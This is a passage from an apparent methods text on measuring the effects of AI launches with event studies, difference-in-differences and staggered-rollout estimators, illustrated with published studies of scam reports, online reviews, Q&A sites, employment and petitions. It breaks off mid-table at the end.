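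TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, opened Chainabuse to the public on 18 May 2022. The site then held "hundreds of reports", according to the company's *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). Yet Luu and Samuel's series begins 16 months earlier, at about 529 reports a week, and 72 of the 100 weeks that determine the counterfactual fall before the site opened.

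The early reports probably came from an older reporting site, Bitcoinabuse.com. TRM Labs (2023) announced on 11 October 2023, the day after the data end, that it had bought that site and merged all past reports into one platform. If Luu and Samuel's data already included the older site's records, the "before" period consists mostly of one site's reports, while the "after" period combines reports from two.

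A new reporting site also receives more reports as people hear of it, so its reports would rise at an increasing rate even if the number of scams stayed the same. The Block's *TRM Labs unveils community-driven scam reporting platform* (2022) explains that anyone can post a report to Chainabuse's public forum. Chainabuse opened with six partner organisations, and TRM Labs announced 17 more in October 2023, including wallets and apps whose users can report scams. TRM Labs has not said how many people filed reports each month, the figure needed to correct for this growth.

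The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's launch, and its lawyers said that it might have more than a million creditors. The lender BlockFi followed on 28 November. Customers who had lost access to their money were obvious targets for criminals offering to recover it, and they had a new reason to report anything that looked like fraud. This could have raised the Chainabuse count at almost exactly the time ChatGPT launched. It would not explain more attacks on servers, so a sceptic would need a separate explanation for the rise in AbuseIPDB reports, such as the season or a change in who reports.

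Luu and Samuel made two checks of their own. They re-estimated both series with ARIMA models, and in the Chainabuse model they also controlled for the price of bitcoin, since higher prices might attract more criminals. Both jumps remained statistically significant:

| Jump at the launch | Original 95% interval | ARIMA 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 518,000 to 1,720,000 |
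| Chainabuse | 416 to 1,028 | 58 to 1,342 |

The correlation between neighbouring weeks was about 0.6 in both series, so the correction was necessary. On Chainabuse, the correction doubled the standard error, and the effect could now be from about 6% to 140% of the projected level. The steeper trend after the launch, which Luu and Samuel present as a sustained long-term increase, is no longer significant (p = 0.26).

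The ARIMA models show that autocorrelation alone probably didn't produce the jumps. They can't show what did, because the FTX collapse, Christmas or a new group of reporters could have produced the same result. The bitcoin price isn't a proxy for the FTX collapse, which lowered the price but also gave scammers a million new targets. Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would help to exclude other explanations, and they advise caution about causality. Their estimates are reasonable evidence that reports rose around the end of 2022, but weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the rise.

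### Pooling many launches

An event study can reduce the influence of any one coincidence by averaging over many launches. For each day k before or after a launch, the researcher computes

average over launches of (Y on day k − Y in the period before that launch).

When a study averages the changes around ten launches, a bankruptcy that coincides with one of them shifts the average by only a tenth of its effect. This estimate describes a typical release's effect relative to what was already on the market, and it depends on which launch dates the researcher includes.

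Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut prices, released a model or did both. They studied customer reviews of businesses on Trustpilot. Some of these reviews are verified, meaning that Trustpilot has linked them to a confirmed transaction. Fake reviews should be much more common among unverified reviews, so Lerman and colleagues compared the change in unverified reviews with the change in verified ones. They used the seven days before and after each date and left out the day itself. The sample contained 2.8 million reviews of about 72,000 companies.

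After the ten dates, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. The change was largest three to five days after the event, and the two kinds of review had not clearly diverged in the week before. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses use new models to attack competitors more than to praise themselves.

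The effect is small. Applied to all unverified reviews in the ten weeks after the events, 0.34% comes to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews, which could still matter to the businesses concerned. Lerman and colleagues consider the estimate a lower bound because Trustpilot removes many fake reviews before anyone can collect them.

A change in which reviews Trustpilot removes could also explain these shifts. The published estimates imply that roughly 50% of unverified reviews have five stars and 40% have one. If Trustpilot's filter removed an extra 2% of the five-star reviews, their share would fall by 0.5 percentage points and the one-star share would rise by 0.4, almost exactly as observed, even with no new fake complaints. Lerman and colleagues can't rule out a change in filtering, but they consider a general one unlikely because a platform would probably react more slowly than the people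 who write fake reviews, and because the effects were concentrated among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews.

Other results in the study fit the filtering explanation at least as well. The number of unverified reviews did not rise relative to verified ones, and by one measure it fell slightly. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more closely than human ones, but the similarity of reviews did not change. They did find some evidence of bursts, in which one company receives 20 to 99 unverified reviews in a day. The bursts peaked about three days after the events, and a filter that merely removed more reviews would not produce them.

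The published standard errors probably understate the statistical uncertainty. They are calculated as if the companies were independent of one another, but all 72,000 went through the same ten events. A change at Trustpilot that affected unverified reviews in one of those weeks would have affected thousands of companies at once. Repeating the analysis with many random sets of ten dates would show how often changes of this size occur by chance.

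Splitting the events by type leaves even fewer dates in each group. The effect appears for the four dates with only a new model, but not for the four with only a price cut or the two with both. Lerman and colleagues conclude that capability matters more than price. But all four model releases fell between May and December 2024, while half of the price cuts were in 2023. One of those "price cuts" came on 1 March 2023, the same day OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to developers, and ratings moved after it. One of the four releases was a voice model, launched a week before Christmas. With so few dates, the difference could easily come from something other than the type of event.

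### Bond yields measure beliefs

Market prices can react to a launch within minutes, but they reflect what investors expect. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied the yield on US government bonds, which is the annual return to an investor who buys at the current price. Economic theory links long-term yields to expected growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. The same holds for people who expect a catastrophe, because savings would be of no use to them.

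Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term bond yields fell around the releases of leading AI models, almost all of which were closed, meaning that their developers did not release the weights. Together, the 2023 and 2024 releases appeared to lower yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. Such a large effect from a few product launches would be surprising, and in theory yields should rise if investors come to believe that AI will transform the economy.

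Björkegren extended the list to 47 releases, 23 of them open models. Between 15 trading days before a release and 15 after it, the yield on 30-year bonds changed as follows:

| Releases | Change in yield, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Closed models | −0.13 to −0.18 |
| Open models | +0.11 to +0.15 |

Pooling all 47 launches gave an effect close to zero. The cumulative effect of AI releases on yields therefore seemed large or very small depending on which launches the researcher counted.

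The windows overlap heavily. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days make 1,457 days, in a period with only about 700, so an average day belongs to two of them. Björkegren handles this with a regression in which each day's change in yield is the sum of the effects of all the releases nearby:

change in yield on day t = usual daily change + effects of nearby closed releases + effects of nearby open releases + error.

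This works if the effects simply add up. It would fail if, for example, investors paid less attention to the second release in a week.

Björkegren also drew 5,000 random sets of placebo dates. The difference between open and closed releases was larger than chance would normally produce, and neither a model's quality nor its country of origin explained it. The rise after open releases was less certain. In one version of the test, it mostly stayed within the range covering 90% of the random draws.

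Even if the releases caused these movements, the movements would not show that open models raise growth or that closed ones lower it. Investors may expect open models to lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, or think that open models make both very good and very bad futures more likely. They may also be wrong. A bond yield can change on launch day, before anyone has used the model.

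## Comparing exposed and less exposed groups

A comparison group can deal with some of the problems that a before-and-after design leaves open, such as the Christmas season. But OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on one day, so there was no large group that got it later. Researchers instead compare groups that the tool should affect to different degrees. The usual regression is

log(count) = unit term + month term + β × exposure × after + error.

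A unit can be a website, an online community or an occupation. Its exposure is a fixed score, often 0 or 1, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The unit and month terms are fixed effects, as in the Reddit study. β is the additional change, in logs, at an exposure of 1 compared with an exposure of 0.

The month terms absorb any effect that all units share, so the design measures only differences between groups. Suppose a launch reduces posts by 16% on sites with an exposure score of 0.8 and by 4% on sites with a score of 0.2. Using the low-scoring sites as the comparison group gives 0.84 / 0.96 = 0.875, a fall of 12.5%, which understates the 16% fall on the high-scoring sites. Entering the scores in the regression gives a fall of about 20% for a fully exposed site, but this is right only if the effect grows in proportion to the score.

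### How researchers assign exposure

Some researchers sort units by judgement. Ibrahim and Zaki sorted 157 Reddit communities by asking what a satisfying reply would look like in each. They put a community in the exposed group if the reply would be a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis, because a language model could supply those. Someone who has already seen the counts may put shrinking communities in the exposed group. Ibrahim and Zaki assigned the groups before computing any outcome, then applied fixed rules about age and size, which removed six communities.

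Studies of employment often use task ratings instead. In the best-known set, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 rated the tasks that make up each occupation. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require additional software. These ratings describe what a model could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Highly rated occupations also differ from low-rated ones in other ways, including education. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. Anything that reduces graduates' employment after a launch can therefore look like an effect of AI.

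Usage data come closer to what people do. The Anthropic Economic Index, for instance, estimates how many conversations with the chatbot Claude concern each occupation's tasks. But it covers only one company's customers, so an occupation whose members prefer another chatbot will look less exposed than it is. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) tests for this by rerunning one difference-in-differences regression with the same workers and controls, changing only the exposure scores. Any differences in the results must come from the scores, even if the parallel trends assumption fails.

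Usage can also result from the change under study, since a firm that has stopped hiring juniors may use AI more. Measuring usage before the release avoids this problem, but only for later models, because hardly anyone used a chatbot of this kind before ChatGPT. Agreement between usage and ratings is also not always independent confirmation. Meng and Chen point out that one usage-based measure counts a task only if the Eloundou ratings already class it as feasible.

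### Stack Overflow and four other sites

The best-known early result is about people seeking help online. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four other sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two of these were mathematics sites, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Users of the other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, could not officially access ChatGPT.

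Over the six months after the launch, Stack Overflow's posts were on average 15% lower relative to the other sites. The weekly estimates began to decline steadily about eight weeks after the launch and levelled off at a fall of around 25% by the end of April 2023, which fits gradual uptake. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2023), an earlier version of the study, used data from 2019 onwards and allowed each site its own linear trend. It found an average fall of 16%, so the result does not depend on assuming that the sites had identical trends.

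Other details suggest that ChatGPT caused the decline. Posts fell most for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT presumably had the most training data. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) compares the site with its own previous year and also finds that the decline accelerated. It finds that the remaining questions became longer and harder too, which would make sense if people had taken their easier questions to a chatbot.

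The main weakness is that only one site was exposed. Stack Overflow had already shrunk from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and the estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened to it alone in early 2023. The published standard error allows for unusual months that affected all five sites, but not for how far a site like Stack Overflow might drift from the others by itself, because there is no second exposed site to compare it with.

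Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend the comparison beyond mid-2023, because language models had by then become better at mathematics and more widely available in Russia and China. The four sites were therefore no longer a good guide to what would have happened without chatbots.

### Advice communities and hobby communities

Published estimates of ChatGPT's effect on help-seeking vary widely. Ibrahim and Zaki list a 14% fall on Stack Overflow (Xue and colleagues, 2026) and an 8.3% fall in 17 Reddit advice communities (Gao and Hahn, 2025). Other studies found no decline. None of these studies compared the affected communities over the same months with communities that a chatbot could not easily replace.

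Their own comparison of 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities gave the 5.1% rise already described. Its confidence interval rules out falls larger than 3.4%. Every published decline is larger than that except one of 2.6%, which appeared in an early version of the study by Xue and colleagues.

Using more months would not have made the estimate much more precise, because communities slowly drift in different directions and a longer study includes more of that drift. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the standard deviation of the communities' changes rose from 0.310 log units when the two periods were three months apart to 0.349 when they were 24 months apart. If the noise came from random good and bad months, the standard deviation would have fallen as the periods moved further apart and the months averaged out.

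They used placebo dates to measure this drift:

1. Choose a month before ChatGPT existed, such as December 2018, and pretend that the launch happened then.
2. Use the six months from that date (December 2018 to May 2019) as the "after" period and the same calendar months a year earlier as the "before" period. Leave out the months in between.
3. Run the same regression and record the estimate for each group of communities.
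4. Move the date by a month and repeat, stopping before the "after" period reaches ChatGPT's launch.

This produced 66 estimates for each group. Besides the advice communities, Ibrahim and Zaki studied 29 personal-support communities, where people want a response from another human being, and six curiosity communities. All the figures are relative to the hobby communities:

| Communities | At ChatGPT's launch | Placebo average | Placebo range |
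|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Personal support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

The curiosity communities declined at all 66 dates. ChatGPT could still have sped up the decline a little, since the design could only detect an extra fall of about 9% or more.

The personal-support communities show why the spread of the placebo estimates matters as well as their average. These communities had been gaining 11% a year and then lost 1.8%, so subtracting the average drift would suggest that ChatGPT reduced their posts by more than a tenth. But the placebo estimates vary so much that the launch estimate is only one standard deviation below their average, which is not unusual.

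The average drift for the advice communities was close to zero, which supports the comparison, but estimates for individual dates ranged from a fall of 12.5% to a rise of 9.7%. Ibrahim and Zaki do not use this spread as a standard error because neighbouring dates share ten of their twelve months of data. Using it as one for a rough check would widen the confidence interval to about −7% to +19%. The 3.4% limit may therefore be too strict, but a fall of 14% or 25% would still be hard to reconcile with the data.

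### AI-written posts and the 2024–25 window

Post counts could also hold steady if people left and AI-written posts took their place. Ibrahim and Zaki worked out how many such posts it would take to hide the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported. At the bottom of their confidence interval, posts were at 96.6% of the level expected without ChatGPT. If AI had written 5.1% of those posts, people would have written

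0.966 × (1 − 0.051) = 0.917

of the expected number, a fall of 8.3%.

They then ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts and compared the change in its average score between advice and hobby communities, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities, depending on which of four language models they used to calibrate the detector. All four estimates are below 5.1 points, but only one confidence interval lies entirely below it, so a hidden fall of 8.3% is unlikely but not excluded. The detector data come from 2024 and 2025, when AI-written posts were probably more common than in the first six months after the launch, which makes it less likely that such posts hid a fall in early 2023.

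Ibrahim and Zaki found no extra AI-written replies in the advice communities, but replies are harder to check because their detectors could not reliably recognise those written by two of the four models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2.

They also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, in case the decline took time to develop, but advice posts rose by 24% relative to hobby posts. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI-written summaries above its search results in May. The deal may have sent more people to Reddit, while the summaries could have sent more or fewer. The only placebo comparison of this length also showed a rise, of almost 10%.

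The longer comparison still makes a large late decline hard to believe. Search traffic and AI-written posts together would have had to add about a third to the number of posts to turn a true fall of 8.3% into a rise of 24%, and about two thirds to turn a 25% fall into the same rise.

### Why both results could be right

The Reddit result is compatible with the fall on Stack Overflow. Burtch, Lee and Chen studied both sites in 2024 and found a fall of about 20% on Stack Overflow within 15 weeks, but none in Reddit's communities for software developers. The difference may come from the sites more than from the subject. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter posting rules may lead people to take borderline questions to a chatbot instead.

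Their design is also less sensitive than the 3.4% limit suggests. By their own calculation, the smallest fall it could detect with 80% probability was about 14%. The confidence interval extends roughly 8% on either side of the estimate, which happened to be positive. An estimate of zero would have ruled out only falls larger than about 8%. If ChatGPT had reduced advice posts by 8.3%, the study would have found a statistically significant fall only about half the time.

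### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

Before they trust a comparison, researchers usually test whether the groups moved in parallel until the launch. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this by estimating the gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites for each earlier week. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that such a test can miss a divergence that was already under way. The test also cannot rule out a divergence that starts at the launch.

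Roth explains this in *Pre-test with Caution* with a simple case that has one period on each side of the launch. Suppose the exposed communities lose 10% a year relative to the others, the launch has no effect, and each yearly change has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The true drift is twice the standard error, so the test on the year before the launch detects it only about half the time. The change in the year after the launch is also 10% on average, so it is also statistically significant about half the time, which makes the false alarm rate about 50% instead of the intended 5%.

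Looking only at studies that pass the test can increase the bias. The yearly changes before and after the launch are both measured from the same base year. If the exposed communities happen to have an unusually good base year, the earlier decline looks smaller, which makes the study more likely to pass, and the fall after the launch looks larger than it should.

Roth also ran simulations based on 12 published economics papers to see how much a steady drift could bias the estimates if the usual test missed it half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

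A pre-trend test can still help. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated studies with no true effect and found that a drift of a tenth of a standard deviation per period produced false effects in 72% of them. Among the studies that passed the test, 25% showed false effects, which is still five times the intended rate. The placebo dates are more informative because they estimate the size of the drift, whereas a pre-trend test shows only whether it is statistically significant.

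### Putting bounds on the drift

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) replaces the assumption of no drift with a limit on its size. The relative-magnitude rule limits the drift after the launch to at most M̄ times the largest drift before the launch, in either direction. The smoothness rule limits the change in drift from one period to the next to at most M.

Suppose posts in the exposed communities fell by 4 percentage points relative to the comparison group in the year before a launch and by 12 in the year after. The effect of the launch is −12 minus whatever the drift would have been:

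| Assumption | Drift after the launch | Effect of the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | 0 | −12 |
| Drift no larger than before (M̄ = 1) | −4 to +4 | −16 to −8 |
| Drift up to three times as large (M̄ = 3) | −12 to +12 | −24 to 0 |
| Drift continues unchanged (M = 0) | −4 | −8 |
| Drift changes by at most 3 points (M = 3) | −7 to −1 | −11 to −5 |

The conclusion that the launch reduced posts holds unless the drift grew to at least three times its earlier size, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. These ranges leave out sampling error, which Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals include.

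The choice of rule can matter a great deal. If the curiosity communities' average drift would have continued without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT reduced their posts by about 0.5%. The relative-magnitude rule with M̄ = 1, applied to their largest yearly drift, allows effects ranging from a 39% fall to a 9% rise. This range is so wide because the rule lets a years-long decline turn into equally fast growth at launch. The smoothness rule makes more sense for a steady drift like this one.

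### Spillovers between groups

If the launch also reduces the comparison group's count, the estimated fall is too small. Some programmers in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore call their estimated 25% fall a lower bound, but this is correct only if nothing else was reducing Stack Overflow's count relative to the other sites.

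On Reddit, such a spillover would have had to be implausibly large to hide a substantial fall in advice posts. Advice posts rose by 5.1% relative to hobby posts, so if ChatGPT had reduced advice posts by 8.3%, it would also have had to reduce hobby posts by about 13%. The hobby communities mostly share projects and photographs, so they should lose fewer posts to a chatbot than the advice communities.

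Comparing the two groups counts people who move between them twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and a launch leads 100 of the exposed workers to take other jobs instead. The groups now have 900 and 1,100 workers. Total employment is unchanged, but exposed employment is 18% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment in the other jobs.

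### Young workers in exposed jobs

A similar pattern appears in the most prominent study of AI and employment, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other occupations. But total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% does not measure jobs lost. The gap came from reduced hiring, and some graduates may have taken a first job in a less exposed occupation instead.

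Older workers show no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would affect everyone in an occupation equally. However, the size of the gap depends on whether the regression adjusts for education. Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of college graduates reduces the difference to 9 points. It isn't clear which figure is better. The adjustment removes other shocks to graduates' jobs, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

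Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute an earlier version of the gap mainly to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's launch and just as the US central bank began raising rates. They also argue that using a narrow age band exaggerates any slowdown in hiring. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age and hires nobody for a year, its 25-year-olds leave the 22-to-25 age band and no new 22-year-olds join. The number of workers in that band therefore falls by a quarter, even without dismissals.

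Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their estimate also barely changed when they adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, although they acknowledge that their measure of this response may not suit office work well.

Relative employment was already falling before the launch. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It peaked in mid-2020, was back at its old level by November 2022, and has since fallen by another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level. But extending the decline from mid-2020 to November 2022 in a straight line would predict a further fall of about 19 points by June 2026, enough to account for the entire 17-point drop. How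 much of that drop is due to AI depends on which path employment would have followed without it, and this can't be determined from the payroll data.

Meng and Chen compared the recent period with earlier downturns, which work much like placebo dates. Using US government data, they measured how much employment among workers aged 22 to 24 fell in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same change for workers aged 35 to 44. The relative fall was 16.3% in the recent period, 15.5% around the 2001 recession and 17.6% around the 2008–09 recession. A gap of this size can therefore arise without generative AI. The recent period does differ in that the estimate for older workers is slightly positive, though imprecise, whereas exposed employment fell in both age groups in the earlier downturns.

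The size of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll records but only 2.2 in a large census survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their figures as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's causal effect.

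## Rollouts that reach different groups at different times

Graduates and warehouse workers differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Staggered adoption lets researchers instead compare groups that already have a tool with similar groups that don't have it yet.

Several start dates also help to rule out coincidences. Suppose a messaging platform opens an AI writing tool to one region in January, another in April and a third in July, and scam complaints rise in each region just after it gets the tool. A new toll-road scam could explain the rise in April but not the rises in January and July. If the scam reached all three regions at once, comparing the regions would also largely cancel out its effect. Another cause could produce the same pattern only if it followed the rollout from region to region.

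A platform may release a tool first in regions where its business is already growing, so the design still needs parallel trends between the groups that have the tool and those that are waiting. It also requires that the waiting groups don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the tool.

### How the usual regression goes wrong

Researchers long analysed such rollouts with the same kind of regression as in other group comparisons:

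count = unit term + month term + β × has access + error.

"Has access" switches from 0 to 1 in the month when a unit gets the tool. Economists call this a two-way fixed-effects regression because it includes unit and month terms. *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time* explains that it compares units whose access changes with units whose access does not. Units that already have the tool therefore also serve as a comparison.

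Suppose two regions would each have 100 complaints a month without the tool. The tool adds 10 complaints in a region's first month of access and 20 in its second.

| Complaints | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region (access from month 2) | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Late region (access from month 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Between months 1 and 2, the late region is a good comparison for the early one:

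(110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10.

Between months 2 and 3, the late region gets the tool and the early region becomes the comparison:

(110 − 100) − (120 − 110) = 10 − 10 = 0.

The tool added 10 complaints in the late region, but the estimate is zero because the tool's effect in the early region was still growing and added 10 there too.

Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (2021) that β is a weighted average of all such two-group, two-period comparisons. Here the two comparisons have equal weight, so the regression reports an effect of 5. The true effects are 10 and 20 in the early region and 10 in the late one, an average of 13.3. Written in terms of those three effects, the estimate is

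β = 1 × 10 − ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 5.

The regression gives the early region's second month a negative weight, so the more complaints the tool adds in that month, the lower the estimate. If the tool had added 40 complaints that month instead of 20, the estimate would have been −5, which would wrongly suggest that the tool prevented complaints.

The 2022 paper *Two-stage differences in differences* gives another explanation of the problem, which is that the regression attributes part of the tool's effect to the unit and month terms. In the example, the regression estimates that the early region's permanent level is 5 complaints higher than the late region's, although both would have stayed at 100 without the tool.

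The error disappears if the effect is constant. With 10 extra complaints in every month of access, the formula gives 10 − 5 + 5 = 10. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a related regression that uses changes instead of levels. In that regression, only long-run effects can have negative weights, so the error arises when long-run effects differ from immediate ones. They usually will differ for AI tools, because uptake is gradual.

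Including a group that never gets the tool also helps. In the example, adding a third region that never gets it and has 100 complaints every month raises the estimate from 5 to 10. The estimate is still below the true average because the early region's second month now has a weight of zero. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) warns that negative weights are common when the data include few periods before the treatment, or include periods when most units already have it.

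### Choosing the comparisons deliberately

Newer methods avoid using units that already have the tool as a comparison. They differ in how they choose the alternative:

| Method | How it estimates the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021) | Takes each group that started together, and compares its change since just before access with the change in units that have not started yet or never will |
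| Sun and Abraham (2021) | Fits a separate effect for each starting group and each month since access, using units that never start, or the last group to start, as the comparison |
| Stacking | Builds a separate dataset around each start date, keeps only comparison units without the tool during that window, and analyses the datasets together |
| Imputation | Estimates the unit and month terms from observations without the tool, uses them to predict the rest, and subtracts the predictions from the actual counts |

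With the third region included, the Callaway–Sant'Anna method recovers all three effects in the example. The early region's complaints rise by 10 and then 20 relative to month 1, the late region's rise by 10 relative to month 2, and the third region's don't change. Imputation gives the same estimates. Without the third region, no region is still waiting for the release in month 3, so these methods can estimate only the early region's effect of 10 in month 2.

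The methods can give different estimates on real data. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method normally measures changes from the last period before access, whereas imputation uses all the earlier periods. Using more periods reduces noise, but if the groups are slowly drifting apart, it can also distort the estimate more, because the drift builds up over a longer time.

Sun and Abraham showed that when effects differ between groups, an ordinary event-study regression can mix effects from one month into the estimates for others, including months before access. A flat line before the start date may then be misleading evidence of parallel trends.

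### Petitions written with AI

The petition site Change.org began testing an AI writing tool on some users in April 2023. It opened the tool to everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October, and to Australians in late December. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compared the three countries with Australia over the eleven weeks from 2 October to 15 December. Their baseline was the 65 weeks before the test. They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they did not know which users had the tool.

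| Outcome | Typical level | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +53.6 | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Median reading level in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Petitions became 49% longer and also more alike, but did not attract more support. The interval for comments rules out an improvement of more than 1.3 percentage points. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures did not improve either.

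Independent raters gave petitions written with access to the tool higher scores for quality and persuasiveness. Before the tool arrived, those qualities predicted success, but afterwards the relationship weakened or reversed. A surrogate index fitted to the older petitions would therefore have predicted more support. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they didn't write themselves.

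These are the effects of having the tool available, averaged over everyone who posted a petition, whether or not they used it. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half the petitions in the countries with access. Australians could already use ChatGPT, so the counterfactual is a world with general chatbots but no writing tool on the petition page.

The data end before Australia got access, so no country that already had the tool serves as a comparison. The failure of two-way fixed effects is therefore not a concern, and the Callaway–Sant'Anna method simply gives an estimate for each week. But the three countries started on the same day, so the study lacks the protection that several start dates provide.

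Events specific to Australia could distort the results. Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October, twelve days after the launch, and the campaign may have changed what they petitioned about. The campaign could hardly explain a 49% jump in length elsewhere, but it could move the share of petitions with a comment by a few points. The main results were similar when Corpus and colleagues analysed civic and other topics separately, and when they used a synthetic control that drew on New Zealand and India.

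The study provides weaker evidence on whether the tool produced more petitions. The number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries, so the researchers used a Bayesian structural time series instead. The estimate was 354 fewer writers, with an interval from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more. If these are weekly figures, as seems likely, the study could have missed a substantial increase, because people in the four countries together posted only about 3,800 petitions a week.

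A separate analysis of 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions does not show whether AI reduced support. Among people who gained access between their petitions, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. But the odds also fell by about 18% among those who never had access and by 34% among those who had access both times. The intervals overlap, so much of the decline may be unrelated to AI.

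### An assistant for customer-support agents

Help desks suit this design because the employer knows who has access and already records each agent's work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the staggered introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

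Issues resolved per hour is a better outcome than the total number of tickets. If chatbots take the easy questions, the remaining tickets become harder for agents both with and without the assistant. That change cancels out when the two groups are compared, as long as the desk sends them the same kinds of tickets.

The comparison can still be biased if agents waiting for the assistant copy useful phrases from colleagues who have it, which would make the estimate too low. It can also be biased if managers give the assistant first to teams they expect to improve anyway.

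A field experiment can prevent this last problem by assigning access at random. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, the lowest-ranked fifth of agents responded about 12% faster when they used AI. The top fifth responded about 9% slower, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Both studies found the largest benefits among weaker agents, but their results differ on whether the best agents become faster.

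Neither result shows how many jobs the tools created or eliminated. An employer whose agents resolve 15% more issues per hour could employ fewer agents, shorten the queue or accept more requests.

### Developers who choose when to start

Workers often decide for themselves when to start using a tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

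Usage logs show in which months each developer used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The main analysis covers 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 used these tools and 113 never did. The estimated effect of using AI depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Effect on log pull requests | Percentage rise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer terms and one term for the period after the mandate | 0.354 | 42% |
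| Developer and month terms (two-way fixed effects) | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
| Imputation | 0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |

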